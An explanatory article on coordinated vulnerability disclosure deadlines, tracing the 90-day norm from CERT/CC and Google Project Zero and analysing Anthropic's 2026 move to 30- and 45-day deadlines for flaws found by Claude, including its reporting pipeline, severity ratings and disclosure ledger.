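# Anthropic's 30-day disclosure deadline for software flaws found by Claude

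## Why do people who find software flaws give the vendor a deadline?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing the details later. The finder may be a hobbyist, an academic, a security firm or an AI company that uses its models to check other people's code. Most finders set a time limit, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a fix exists. For about a decade the usual limit was 90 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, cut its limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Most of the arguments for and against such limits are old, and security researchers and software companies have been having them since at least 2000.

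### One flaw, from mistake to patch

A vulnerability is a software error that an attacker could use to do harm. For example, the programmer of a photo viewer that shows the caption stored in each picture file might set aside room for 100 characters and forget to check the caption's length. A 5,000-character caption would then spill into neighbouring memory and overwrite whatever the program kept there, possibly including the data that determine what it does next. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Here, it would be a picture whose caption gives the attacker control of the computer as soon as someone opens the file.

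A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake. Here it might be a single line that rejects long captions and takes ten minutes to write. Releasing it takes longer, because the vendor (the company that sells the viewer) or the maintainer (the person or group that looks after it, if it is open source) first has to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code and test the new version on every supported system. Users then have to install the new version. The delay between release and installation is called the patch gap.

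A severity rating measures only how much harm a flaw could do, usually as low, medium, high or critical. If a long caption crashes the viewer, the rating will be low. If a stranger can take over the machine by sending a picture, it will be high or critical. Silvanovich (2026) pointed out in *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Project Zero, Google's team for hunting flaws in widely used software, that a severe flaw is no harder or easier to find than a mild one.

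### Three things a finder can do

The finder of the caption flaw can keep quiet until the vendor has fixed it, however long that takes. This suits the vendor, which can fit the repair into its own schedule. Users are safe as long as nobody else finds the flaw. But if an attacker already has it, the silence helps the attacker most, because users don't know there is anything to guard against.

Publishing at once, which security people call full disclosure, lets an alert administrator remove the photo viewer or block picture attachments the same afternoon, and the vendor has to write a patch immediately. But attackers who would never have found the flaw also learn about it, and most people who have a photo viewer don't read security bulletins.

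The finder can also report the flaw privately and set a date for publishing it. This gives the vendor time to write a patch, which users usually get before attackers can read a description of the flaw. If the vendor misses the date, its customers are exposed to a publicly known flaw with no patch to install. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) noted that there was no consensus on which approach kept users safer.

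### The case for a deadline

Vendors delay fixing flaws when the delay doesn't hurt them. Bruce Schneier argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that a flaw is largely an externality to a software company, a cost that falls on somebody else. If an attacker uses the caption flaw to empty a bank account, the user loses the money, while the vendor loses some reputation, and only if people hear about it.

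According to Schneier, vendors at first ignored private reports, and some threatened the finders with legal action. When finders announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, vendors dismissed it as theoretical. Vendors started fixing flaws once finders published all the details. Finders then went back to reporting privately as a compromise, because the threat of publication worked almost as well as publication. Schneier concluded that the compromise would last only while finders were willing to publish.

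Schneier was an advocate, but Google's experience supports his view. For more than a decade, its researchers reported flaws and let the vendor set the date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. In 2010, Google complained that vendors were using the word "responsible" to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers with the same tools found the same flaws.

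A deadline also helps users, who cannot protect themselves from a flaw they have not heard of. Google's 2010 post proposed an upper limit of 60 days for critical flaws, and two months later Google added that the limit was not meant to punish slow vendors. Google had asked how long a critical flaw should go unfixed before users are better off knowing enough to act, for example by switching off a service or restricting access to it.

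These two reasons can call for different deadlines. If the aim is to push the vendor, the deadline succeeds when the patch arrives in time, so it should be a date the vendor can meet. If the aim is to warn users, publication itself helps them, so the right length depends on how soon attackers are likely to know about the flaw, regardless of how quickly the vendor can patch it.

### The case against

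Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The best-known quarrel over this began on 13 October 2014, when Google's Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 to Microsoft. An ordinary user could exploit it to gain administrator privileges, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec Scolds Google For Security Vulnerability Disclosure 'Gotcha'*. The 90-day deadline expired on Sunday 11 January 2015. Microsoft planned to fix the flaw in its regular monthly release two days later and asked Google to wait, but Google published that Sunday. Microsoft (2015) replied that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers would probably suffer.

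It is hard to see how two days of publicity in the Windows case made anyone safer. The defence is that a deadline soon stops being a deadline if the finder extends it for a large company. Google (2015) wrote a month later that deadlines work especially well when the finder enforces them consistently. But in the same post, Google introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. That would have covered the Windows case, so Google in effect conceded Microsoft's point.

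Rushing a fix can also cause harm. Microsoft argued that a vendor must fully assess a flaw, then design and evaluate a fix, before the public learns of the flaw. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. A deadline can therefore speed up the fix for one flaw while delaying the fix for another, possibly worse one.

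Project Zero responds to the main objection by arguing that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws barely changes what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one of the flaws an attacker needs to combine, and completing the attack takes a lot of work. Anyone with the skill to do that work could find other flaws to use instead. Of the 2,131 flaws the team had put under the 90-day deadline by late July 2025, it had published only 95 without a patch. Vendors had fixed the other 95.5% in time.

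The reply is good for the targets Project Zero tends to choose, where a single flaw is seldom enough. It is weaker for the photo viewer, where one flaw may be all the attacker needs. Project Zero itself says that some attackers wait for published flaws that take little extra work to exploit. The argument also depends on exploits taking a lot of work to build.

### Does publication make vendors patch faster?

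People who set deadlines to hurry vendors assume that vendors respond to publicity. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this by measuring how soon vendors patched flaws before and after public disclosure. It found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

That figure looks less certain after a second analysis of the data. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, used records that the team had released for 2001 to 2003. A simple plot showed the opposite pattern, with public flaws staying unpatched for longer than private ones. This is probably because finders kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed dangerous flaws first, so the two groups differed from the start.

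To allow for this, the blog used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for comparing waiting times when some waits have not yet ended. The model adjusted for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. The blog concluded that vendors took 35% longer on average to patch privately reported flaws. The difference was about 90% for mild flaws and 13% for severe ones, and a later version of the model gave an average of 63%.

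This conclusion appears to have the sign backwards. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means that the event, here a patch, tends to arrive sooner. The average coefficient for private reports is positive, so their patches came sooner. The other coefficients fit that reading, since one would expect severe flaws to be patched faster and small vendors to be slower, and the coefficient is positive for severe flaws and negative for small vendors. The effect is also unstable. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients favour private reporting in 2001 and publication in 2003. The fit is also very poor by the blog's own account, with an R-squared of 0.148 in the first version.

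There is real but limited evidence that publicity makes vendors act faster. It comes from records more than twenty years old, and nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. It also compares public flaws with private ones, not different deadlines, so it is no basis for choosing between 90 days and 30.

### How 90 days became the usual figure

CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from finders to vendors. It announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch, unless circumstances were exceptional (CERT/CC, 2000). Critics thought this was too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he acknowledged that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

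CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a deadline shorter than 45 days would not realistically help, since large organisations already find 45 days tough. It also argues against always waiting for a fix, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to publish on their own. CERT/CC allows more time when a fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and less when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

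In 2010, Google suggested a 60-day deadline for critical flaws. It later settled on seven days for flaws that attackers were already using against real targets. Two Google engineers, Chris Evans and Drew Hintz, said in a post quoted by SecurityWeek that the deadline was shorter because such attacks often target a few people, including political activists, whose physical safety may be at risk.

Project Zero started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline, and Google extended it to the rest of the company in February 2015. Google called the deadline middle-of-the-road and "reasonably calibrated for the current state of the industry." CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allowed 120. Google supported its choice with data on how quickly vendors fixed flaws, but gave no estimate of how fast attackers worked.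 Vendors fixed 85% of the first 154 Project Zero flaws they resolved within 90 days. Of those, 73 had been filed since the start of October 2014, and vendors fixed 95% of these within 90 days.

By January 2020 the figure was 97.7%, according to Willis (2020), who wrote Project Zero's policy announcements. Stahie (2021) observed in *Google's Project Zero Changes the 90-Day Disclosure Policy* that no official rule sets how long a researcher must wait. The 90-day deadline had nevertheless spread across the industry, mainly because other finders followed Google's example.

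In 2020 Project Zero tried a variation called "Full 90", in which it published each flaw on day 90 even if the vendor had released a patch on day 20. This gave vendors a reason to finish early, because their users would have more time to install the patch before the flaw was published. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in the time vendors took. They seem to have treated the deadline as a date to meet and responded little to the incentive to beat it.

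The "90 + 30" rule that replaced it in 2021 gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch. If a vendor met that deadline, Project Zero withheld the technical details for another 30 days while users installed the patch. Otherwise, Project Zero published on day 90, unless the vendor had obtained the 14-day grace period. If the patch came during those 14 days, users had less than 30 days to install it, because Project Zero published the details no later than day 120. The pattern was the same for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, but with seven days instead of 90.

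Willis admitted that the extra month would make it harder for defenders to judge their risk and write rules for detecting attacks. He also thought Project Zero would probably shorten the rule to "84 + 28" in 2022, but it did not, and Willis (2025) still described "90 + 30" as the current model. By then he was concerned that the maker of a shared component may have a fix ready while the companies that build products on that component have yet to ship it. A deadline for the original vendor does not shorten that delay, so Project Zero began announcing each report within a week of making it, without technical details. It replaced "90 + 30" only in November 2026, with a schedule that reaches 30 days in 2028.

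Anthropic says the older deadlines assumed that fixes were made at human speed and that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. The history supports the first assumption, since people had to read each report, reproduce the problem, and write and test the repair. Willis wrote that Project Zero preferred to start with a limit most vendors could consistently meet and tighten it later.

Google wrote in 2010 that attackers often rediscovered flaws, and in 2015 that advanced attackers often already knew of the flaws it found in prominent software. Project Zero gave this overlap as a reason for having a deadline, since a vendor could otherwise fix the flaw without urgency. But the 90-day limit rested on a milder assumption, that rediscovery was common enough to justify a deadline but slow enough that a three-month wait would harm users less than publishing the flaw before they had a patch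 to install.

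## What did Anthropic change on 16 November 2026?

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests how well Claude models can find and exploit flaws, announced new disclosure deadlines of 30 and 45 days. These replace a 90-day limit that applied to flaws of any severity unless attackers were already using them. Anthropic also shortened how long it waits for a reply before turning to an outside coordinator, and how long it withholds the full technical details after a patch is released.

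| Period | Old policy | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| From report to publication, critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, medium or low severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| From report to outside coordinator, if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| From patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

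Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that, for a serious flaw, the maintainer loses two thirds of the time it had to check the report, write a fix and release it. Anthropic acknowledges that the shorter deadline may put more pressure on maintainers, and it offers them free tools and suggested patches.

### Which reports fall under the new deadlines?

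Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* contains the full rules. They apply to flaws that Anthropic itself discovers in open-source software, and in closed-source software that it has permission to test. They do not cover flaws that customers find with Claude, and they generally do not cover flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic, which has a separate policy for such reports.

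The deadline depends on when Anthropic reports the flaw. A maintainer has until 31 March 2027 for a high-severity flaw reported on 31 December 2026, but only until 31 January for one reported a day later. The second deadline falls 59 days before the first, so a maintainer who receives both reports should fix the newer flaw first. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines, but Anthropic has given maintainers a final 30 days on serious flaws that are already overdue.

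Anthropic excludes findings that no person has reviewed. Its example is OSS Scanner. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner as a service that sends unreviewed, model-written reports to open-source projects that opt in. Zorz noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to these findings.

This exclusion could be large. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November. It had sent 3,225 of them (63%) without the outside security firm's check that the rest received. Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of these, in which case the new deadlines would presumably cover similar reports in future. The policy text leaves this unclear, because it contains no exclusion for unreviewed findings, only a statement that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each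 one.

### A high-severity flaw reported on 4 January 2027

Suppose Claude finds the caption flaw in the photo viewer, a reviewer rates it high, and Anthropic reports it to the vendor on Monday 4 January 2027. The 30 days run out on 3 February.

If the vendor doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to pass the report to an outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC, on 19 January. The coordinator may know somebody at the company, or the company may take it more seriously. Anthropic will still aim to publish on 3 February. Under the old policy, it would have brought in the coordinator on 3 February and aimed to publish on 4 April. Anthropic now asks for help 15 days sooner, but the coordinator has 15 days to get a fix from the vendor instead of 60. Anthropic would probably publish before CERT/CC's usual 45 days were up.

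If the vendor does reply and is making progress, it can ask for another 14 days, which would move publication to 17 February. Anthropic "may" agree but can refuse. The condition is looser than the one for Google's grace period, which required a scheduled patch. Even with the extension, the vendor has 44 days, less than half the time the old policy allowed without one.

If the vendor releases a patch on 14 January, Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details until about 13 February, so that users have time to install it. It may publish them sooner if they are already public elsewhere, or if they would help defenders stop ongoing attacks. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to install or the software is unusually widespread. In the slowest ordinary case, the vendor gets the extension and releases its patch on the last day, 17 February, and full details come out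 around 19 March, 74 days after the report. Under the old policy, the same sequence would have taken 149 days and ended on 2 June.

A medium-severity flaw reported on the same day would have a deadline of 18 February, or 4 March with the extension.

The schedule is tighter if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic then aims for a patch or a mitigation (a workaround that blocks the attack without removing the flaw) within seven days, by 11 January. It may add seven days, to 18 January, if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time. The policy doesn't cover cases where evidence of attacks emerges more than seven days after the report. If it emerged on 20 January, Anthropic would presumably count seven days from when it learned of the attacks, to 27 January, but it hasn't said so.

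### When can the deadline move further?

Anthropic accepts that some flaws can't be fixed in 30 or 45 days. The first of two examples in its announcement is software that is hard to deploy, such as the software that runs critical infrastructure. For instance, the operator of a power station may be able to update a controller only during a planned shutdown, so a patch that is ready in a week may sit unused for months.

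The other example is a flaw that requires a change to a specification or an RFC, one of the documents that define how internet protocols work. Every product that follows the document correctly has the flaw, and the people responsible for the document have to agree on new wording before anyone can write a lasting fix. In both cases Anthropic will agree a schedule with the vendor, and it sets no upper limit on its length.

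A third exception covers a mistake that many projects share. For example, dozens of photo viewers might have copied the same flawed caption code from an old tutorial. Publishing the flaw in one viewer would show attackers where to look in the others, including those whose maintainers don't yet know about it. Anthropic therefore aims to notify every affected maintainer, and give them the information and support to respond, before the flaw becomes public. Here too it sets no time limit, and contacting every maintainer could take a long time.

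Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances", which include events outside its control and exceptionally complex fixes. It describes the whole schedule as a target that it can depart from if it sees a compelling security reason.

Most of these exceptions are sensible individually, but Anthropic alone decides whether a flaw qualifies, and a vendor can't tell in advance whether its own flaw will. In June 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that similar caveats in the old policy made the practical deadline less straightforward. The new deadlines are shorter, but Anthropic has kept broad discretion to waive them.

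### What does Anthropic publish when a patch comes out?

The policy's two rules about patches seem to conflict. Under the first, Anthropic aims to share details publicly at the deadline or after a patch is released, "whichever comes first". Under the second, it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If the photo viewer's vendor releases a patch on 14 January, Anthropic would publish on or soon after that day under the first rule, and around 13 February under the second.

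Garrity had already called the two statements contradictory in June, when the periods were 90 and 45 days. Anthropic changed the periods in November but kept both statements.

The two rules are compatible if Anthropic means two levels of detail. When the patch comes out, Anthropic could announce that the photo viewer has a high-severity flaw and that users should install the new version. Thirty days later, it could explain how the flaw works and how to reproduce it. This reading fits the wording, since only one of the rules refers to "full technical" details. It also fits the stated purpose of the 30-day wait, which is to let users install the fix before details of how to exploit the flaw are public.

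Anthropic's earlier statements support this, because they also count the wait from the patch. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues promised in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) to release the documents behind certain findings "no later than 90 plus 45 days" after reporting them, so the two periods could run one after the other. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing important software, gave the rule as 90 days or, if a patch came sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Neither statement calls for publishing everything on the day of the patch.

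But the policy doesn't define the two levels, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't seem to have them. The dashboard's ledger of findings doesn't name the software or the type of flaw until a finding's disclosure window closes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the finding's entry then links to a page that names the project, the type of flaw and its severity, and adds Anthropic's analysis where the report has enough substance. The page also offers a file that can contain the technical details and the steps for reproducing the flaw.

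So if a patch closes the window, Anthropic publishes everything on the dashboard as soon as the patch comes out. If the window stays open until the 30 days are over, Anthropic publishes nothing about the flaw there at that point, and "whichever comes first" has no effect on the dashboard. Anthropic leaves it to the maintainer whether to publish its own security advisory in the meantime. For the photo viewer, attackers could read instructions for reproducing the flaw on 14 January in the first case, but would have to work it out from the patch until 13 February in the second.

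The vocabulary is confusing because "disclosure" usually means publication in the policy, while a "disclosed" flaw on the dashboard is one that Anthropic has reported privately. Coopersmith (2026) warned readers of a security mailing list about the dashboard's usage in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

Anthropic could word its deadline more clearly. Trail of Bits, a security research company, has a "90 + 30" policy similar to Project Zero's, and a vendor can work out the disclosure date from that one rule.

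If the two-level reading is right, the new time limits change what a vendor gains by patching. Under the old policy, a patch on day 20 brought full details on day 65, 25 days before Anthropic would have published an unpatched flaw. For serious flaws, patching can no longer bring publication forward, because the wait after a patch is now as long as the deadline itself. A patch on day 20 means full details on day 50, while an unpatched flaw becomes public on day 30. For medium and low-severity flaws, a patch in the first two weeks still brings the full details forward slightly.

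### Who decides how severe a flaw is?

Under the old policy, a severity rating had no effect on the deadline unless attackers were already using the flaw. Now the deadline for a high-severity flaw is 15 days shorter than for a medium one. Anthropic doesn't explain the split in its announcement. Its main argument, that somebody else is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, applies to mild flaws too if, as Silvanovich wrote, severe flaws are no easier to find. The better reason for the split is that a severe flaw does more harm if an attacker finds it during the wait.

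A flaw can have up to three ratings. Claude gives one when it first analyses the flaw. If an outside security firm reviews the finding, the firm gives another, and the maintainer may add its own. The dashboard includes a table that compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
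| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88.0% of cases. They disagreed on 225 findings, but most of those disagreements would not affect the deadline. In 124 cases, one rated the flaw critical and the other rated it high, and both ratings mean a 30-day deadline. In another six, one rated the flaw medium and the other rated it low, and both ratings mean 45 days.

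The remaining 95 findings, about 5% of the total, cross the line between high and medium. Claude rated 57 of them critical or high when the firms rated them medium or low, and the other 38 were the reverse. If Claude's rating set the deadline, maintainers would have 15 fewer days for the 57 flaws than under the firms' ratings, and 15 more days for the 38.

The 5% probably makes Claude look better at rating severity than it is. In its May update, Anthropic reported that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, had rated critical or high. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as critical or high. The other 493, or 31% of the real flaws, evidently should have been rated lower. In the November table, the equivalent figure is 57 out of 1,430, or 4%.

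Much of the gap is more likely to come from selection than from any improvement in Claude in the meantime. The table covers only findings on the ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, more than three times as many as the table includes. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws when deciding what to report, so a flaw that a firm has downgraded is less likely to appear. The table is still a reasonable guide to the flaws that will have a deadline, since those are the ones Anthropic reports.

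The maintainer's rating matters more, because Anthropic says it will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree. If Anthropic has credible evidence of attacks, though, the seven-day limit applies whatever the maintainer thinks. Deferring is reasonable because a maintainer knows how people use the software and whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. But it also lets a maintainer move the caption flaw's deadline from 3 February to 18 February by rating the flaw medium.

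Anthropic notes that a maintainer typically gives its severity rating in a published security advisory, and for many flaws that will be too late to affect the deadline. Unless the maintainer disputes the severity when it first replies, someone else's rating has to set the date, and Anthropic hasn't said whether that is Claude's or the firm's.

Maintainers disagree with Claude far more often than the firms do. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the ledger entries that had both Claude's and the maintainer's ratings. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3%. So at least 40% of them would get 45 days under the maintainer's rating but 30 under Claude's. Garrity didn't give the number of entries, but it was probably small, since the ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws at the time.

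Garrity suspected that Claude was making a generic judgement without expert guidance on how to rate severity. He couldn't check, because the ledger lists each rating without its component scores. The maintainers he looked at had little reason to rate flaws low to get a later deadline, since the old policy gave every severity the same 90 days. From January they will have a reason to, and without the component scores an outsider won't be able to tell whether a maintainer lowered a rating honestly or to get more time.

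## How does a flaw found by Claude reach the maintainer and then the public?

Anthropic's disclosure programme grew out of the work of its Frontier Red Team, which had about 15 researchers in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026). That month Anthropic announced that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 flaws in open-source software. Experts had missed them for decades, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security*, and the company was still checking them and contacting maintainers.

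Anthropic named three of the 500 flaws as examples. Malcolm (2026) pointed out in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that none of the three seemed to have a CVE record, the numbered public entry that administrators use to look up a known flaw. Two of the fixes were in the projects' source code but not yet in a released version, so most users didn't have them.

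On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which used the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened its public dashboard on 22 May, by which time it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, as Coopersmith told the mailing list the next day. On 8 October it added OSS Scanner, its opt-in service for unreviewed reports. By 2 November Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects, and the dashboard's figures for that day were still the latest on 21 November.

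### From candidate to report

A finding begins as a candidate, which Anthropic defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before anyone has checked it. For the photo viewer, a candidate might be a crash on opening a picture with a 5,000-character caption, along with Claude's explanation of the cause.

Anthropic can pass the candidate to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the crash, decides whether the flaw is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. It also has to check whether a fix already exists, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Anthropic can instead report the flaw directly to the maintainer.

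Under its policy, Anthropic labels reports that come from AI and includes a suggested patch if it has one. It also tries to agree on a pace with the maintainer before sending many reports to one project.

The dashboard gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported after the firm's review | 1,862 |
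| Reported directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one in six candidate flaws. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to Anthropic's limited human capacity to validate findings. But validation can't be the only bottleneck, because the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings and only 1,862 had reached a maintainer as reviewed reports. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates that don't need reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

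### What does "valid" mean?

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. These include real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they are in code that an attacker can't normally reach. The figure therefore measures how often Claude is right that a mistake exists. A maintainer may care more about how often a report is worth reading.

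*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that penetration testers, who are paid to look for ways into systems, checked 97 findings that an early version of OSS Scanner had rated high or critical. One was wrong, and 11 were real but duplicated a known issue or another finding. The other 85 (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The dashboard's method would also count the 11 duplicates as valid, which raises the figure to 99%.

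Maintainers can judge findings more harshly than outside reviewers do. Garrity cited Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl file-transfer project and received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are far too few to compare with 6,376, but Stenberg knows curl better than an outside reviewer does. Anthropic calls the number of valid findings only one proxy for the programme's impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

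The 94.2% also can't be applied to the candidates still waiting. Because Anthropic puts serious findings first, the firms haven't reviewed a random sample.

In the November update, Anthropic lowered its totals for flaws reported, flaws reported directly, and reports acknowledged. It had discovered that many of its reports duplicated others. Duplicates are easy to produce because one error can crash a program in several ways. Claude might log the caption flaw once for a picture opened from a disk and again for a picture opened from an email, and the vendor would get two reports. Anthropic also stopped counting some findings that it had withdrawn. The total for reports reviewed by outside firms didn't fall, so most of the duplicates were probably among the direct reports.

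### The wait before the report

The 30 or 45 days start only when Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, so a finding that is waiting for review has no deadline. Anthropic promises only to notify maintainers "as soon as possible".

Suppose Claude finds the caption flaw on 1 September 2026, but the finding waits in a queue and the vendor doesn't get a report until 4 January 2027. When Anthropic publishes on 3 February, it will have known about the flaw for 155 days, and the vendor will have known for 30.

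This weakens Anthropic's main argument for the change. If other people with AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, they can find it during the first 125 days as well as the last 30. The earlier period is arguably worse, because the vendor can't start on a fix. Anthropic has shortened the time maintainers have to fix a flaw but hasn't limited how long it can take to report one to them.

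The queue of unreported candidates is also growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, it grew by more than half, from 21,423 to 32,879, because the total number of candidates rose from 23,019 to 37,966 while the number of reported flaws rose by only 3,491. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then. Many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, so the true backlog is smaller. But by September, Garrity had found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

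Anthropic couldn't solve this by sending everything at once. By May, some maintainers had already asked it to slow down, and if it sent unreviewed reports, they would have to do the checking that the firms now do. Limiting how long a flaw can wait before it is reported would help only if someone had time to read the extra reports.

### OSS Scanner

Anthropic's OSS Scanner lets maintainers skip the queue if they are willing to check findings themselves. It is free, but a project's core maintainers have to apply. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for established projects that are critical to infrastructure or users' security and already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The photo viewer in the running example couldn't join if it were a commercial product.

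Each project gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email. Later scans look for flaws in new code and flaws that Claude missed. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as potentially hostile and how to rate severity. That could reduce the disagreements over severity described earlier, since Claude otherwise rates flaws without knowing the project's rules.

The reports seem good enough for at least some projects. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec's outlet that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He said Anthropic's, including unedited model output, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially valued reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those immediately.

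The rules that Pogorelec described in October, if they still hold, suggest that an unreviewed finding from OSS Scanner has no mandatory deadline. If Anthropic later validates the finding through its ordinary disclosure programme, a 90-day period may start when Anthropic tells the maintainer that the finding has been validated. From January, that period would presumably be 30 or 45 days.

A project that signs up could therefore have more time to fix a flaw than one that doesn't. If OSS Scanner reported a high-severity flaw on 1 February and Anthropic validated it on 1 April, the maintainer would have until 1 May, 89 days after the first report. A maintainer outside the scheme might first hear of the same flaw on 1 April and have 30 days.

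### Do direct reports have a deadline?

Some direct reports seem to fall under the exclusion for findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who specifically ask for them. Garrity put the number of such reports at 1,129 in June, which was every direct report Anthropic had sent by then. But the dashboard now lists such requests as only one reason for reporting directly, and describes the other direct reports as lacking "the same independent check".

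Anthropic's own security team triaged at least one of Claude's findings, a flaw in Linux, according to Anthropic's page about it, *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026). Claude had found the flaw by static analysis, which means examining code without running it. Nobody had yet reproduced the flaw, which an outside firm would have tried to do.

Whether this Linux report would have a deadline under the new rules depends on which document one reads. Somebody at Anthropic reviewed the finding, which is enough under the November announcement. Under the policy, the finding should also be confirmed, and it is doubtful that anyone can confirm a flaw without reproducing it.

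On the most natural reading, a check by Anthropic's own staff is enough to start the disclosure period. The exclusion would then cover OSS Scanner and the unreviewed findings that maintainers request, but not every direct report. Until Anthropic confirms this, a maintainer who receives a direct report should ask whether a person has checked it and when Anthropic intends to publish.

### From report to advisory

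Anthropic counts a report as acknowledged once the maintainer has responded. Maintainers had responded to 71% of reports by 2 November, leaving 1,452 unanswered. Some of those were probably only days old. But if a similar share goes unanswered next year, Anthropic will have to pass hundreds of reports to outside coordinators after 15 days, and coordinators have limited staff too.

A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, even if nobody has installed it. The total of 629 is probably too low. Anthropic explained, in a passage that SecurityWeek quoted in May, that some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it and that the company then relies on Claude to spot the change in the project's code.

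The maintainer also decides whether to publish a security advisory. By November, Anthropic's findings had 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are similar notices on the site where many open-source projects keep their code. The combined total of 733 is larger than the number of patched flaws, partly because a flaw can have both, and one FreeBSD finding has two CVE numbers. The total also includes advisories for flaws that don't yet have a patch.

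### How the disclosure ledger works

While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of the flaw's description rather than the description itself, so that readers can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the text.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its hash, or to write a second document with the same hash. Anthropic uses a standard hash function, SHA-3-512, whose 512-bit output is usually written as 128 characters.

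For the photo viewer, Anthropic would put these details into a text file:

- the finding's identifier, the name of the project, and a title
- the type of flaw, its location, and the version of the code that Claude examined
- the times when Claude found the flaw and Anthropic created the record
- the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm
- the description, the technical details, and the steps for reproducing the flaw
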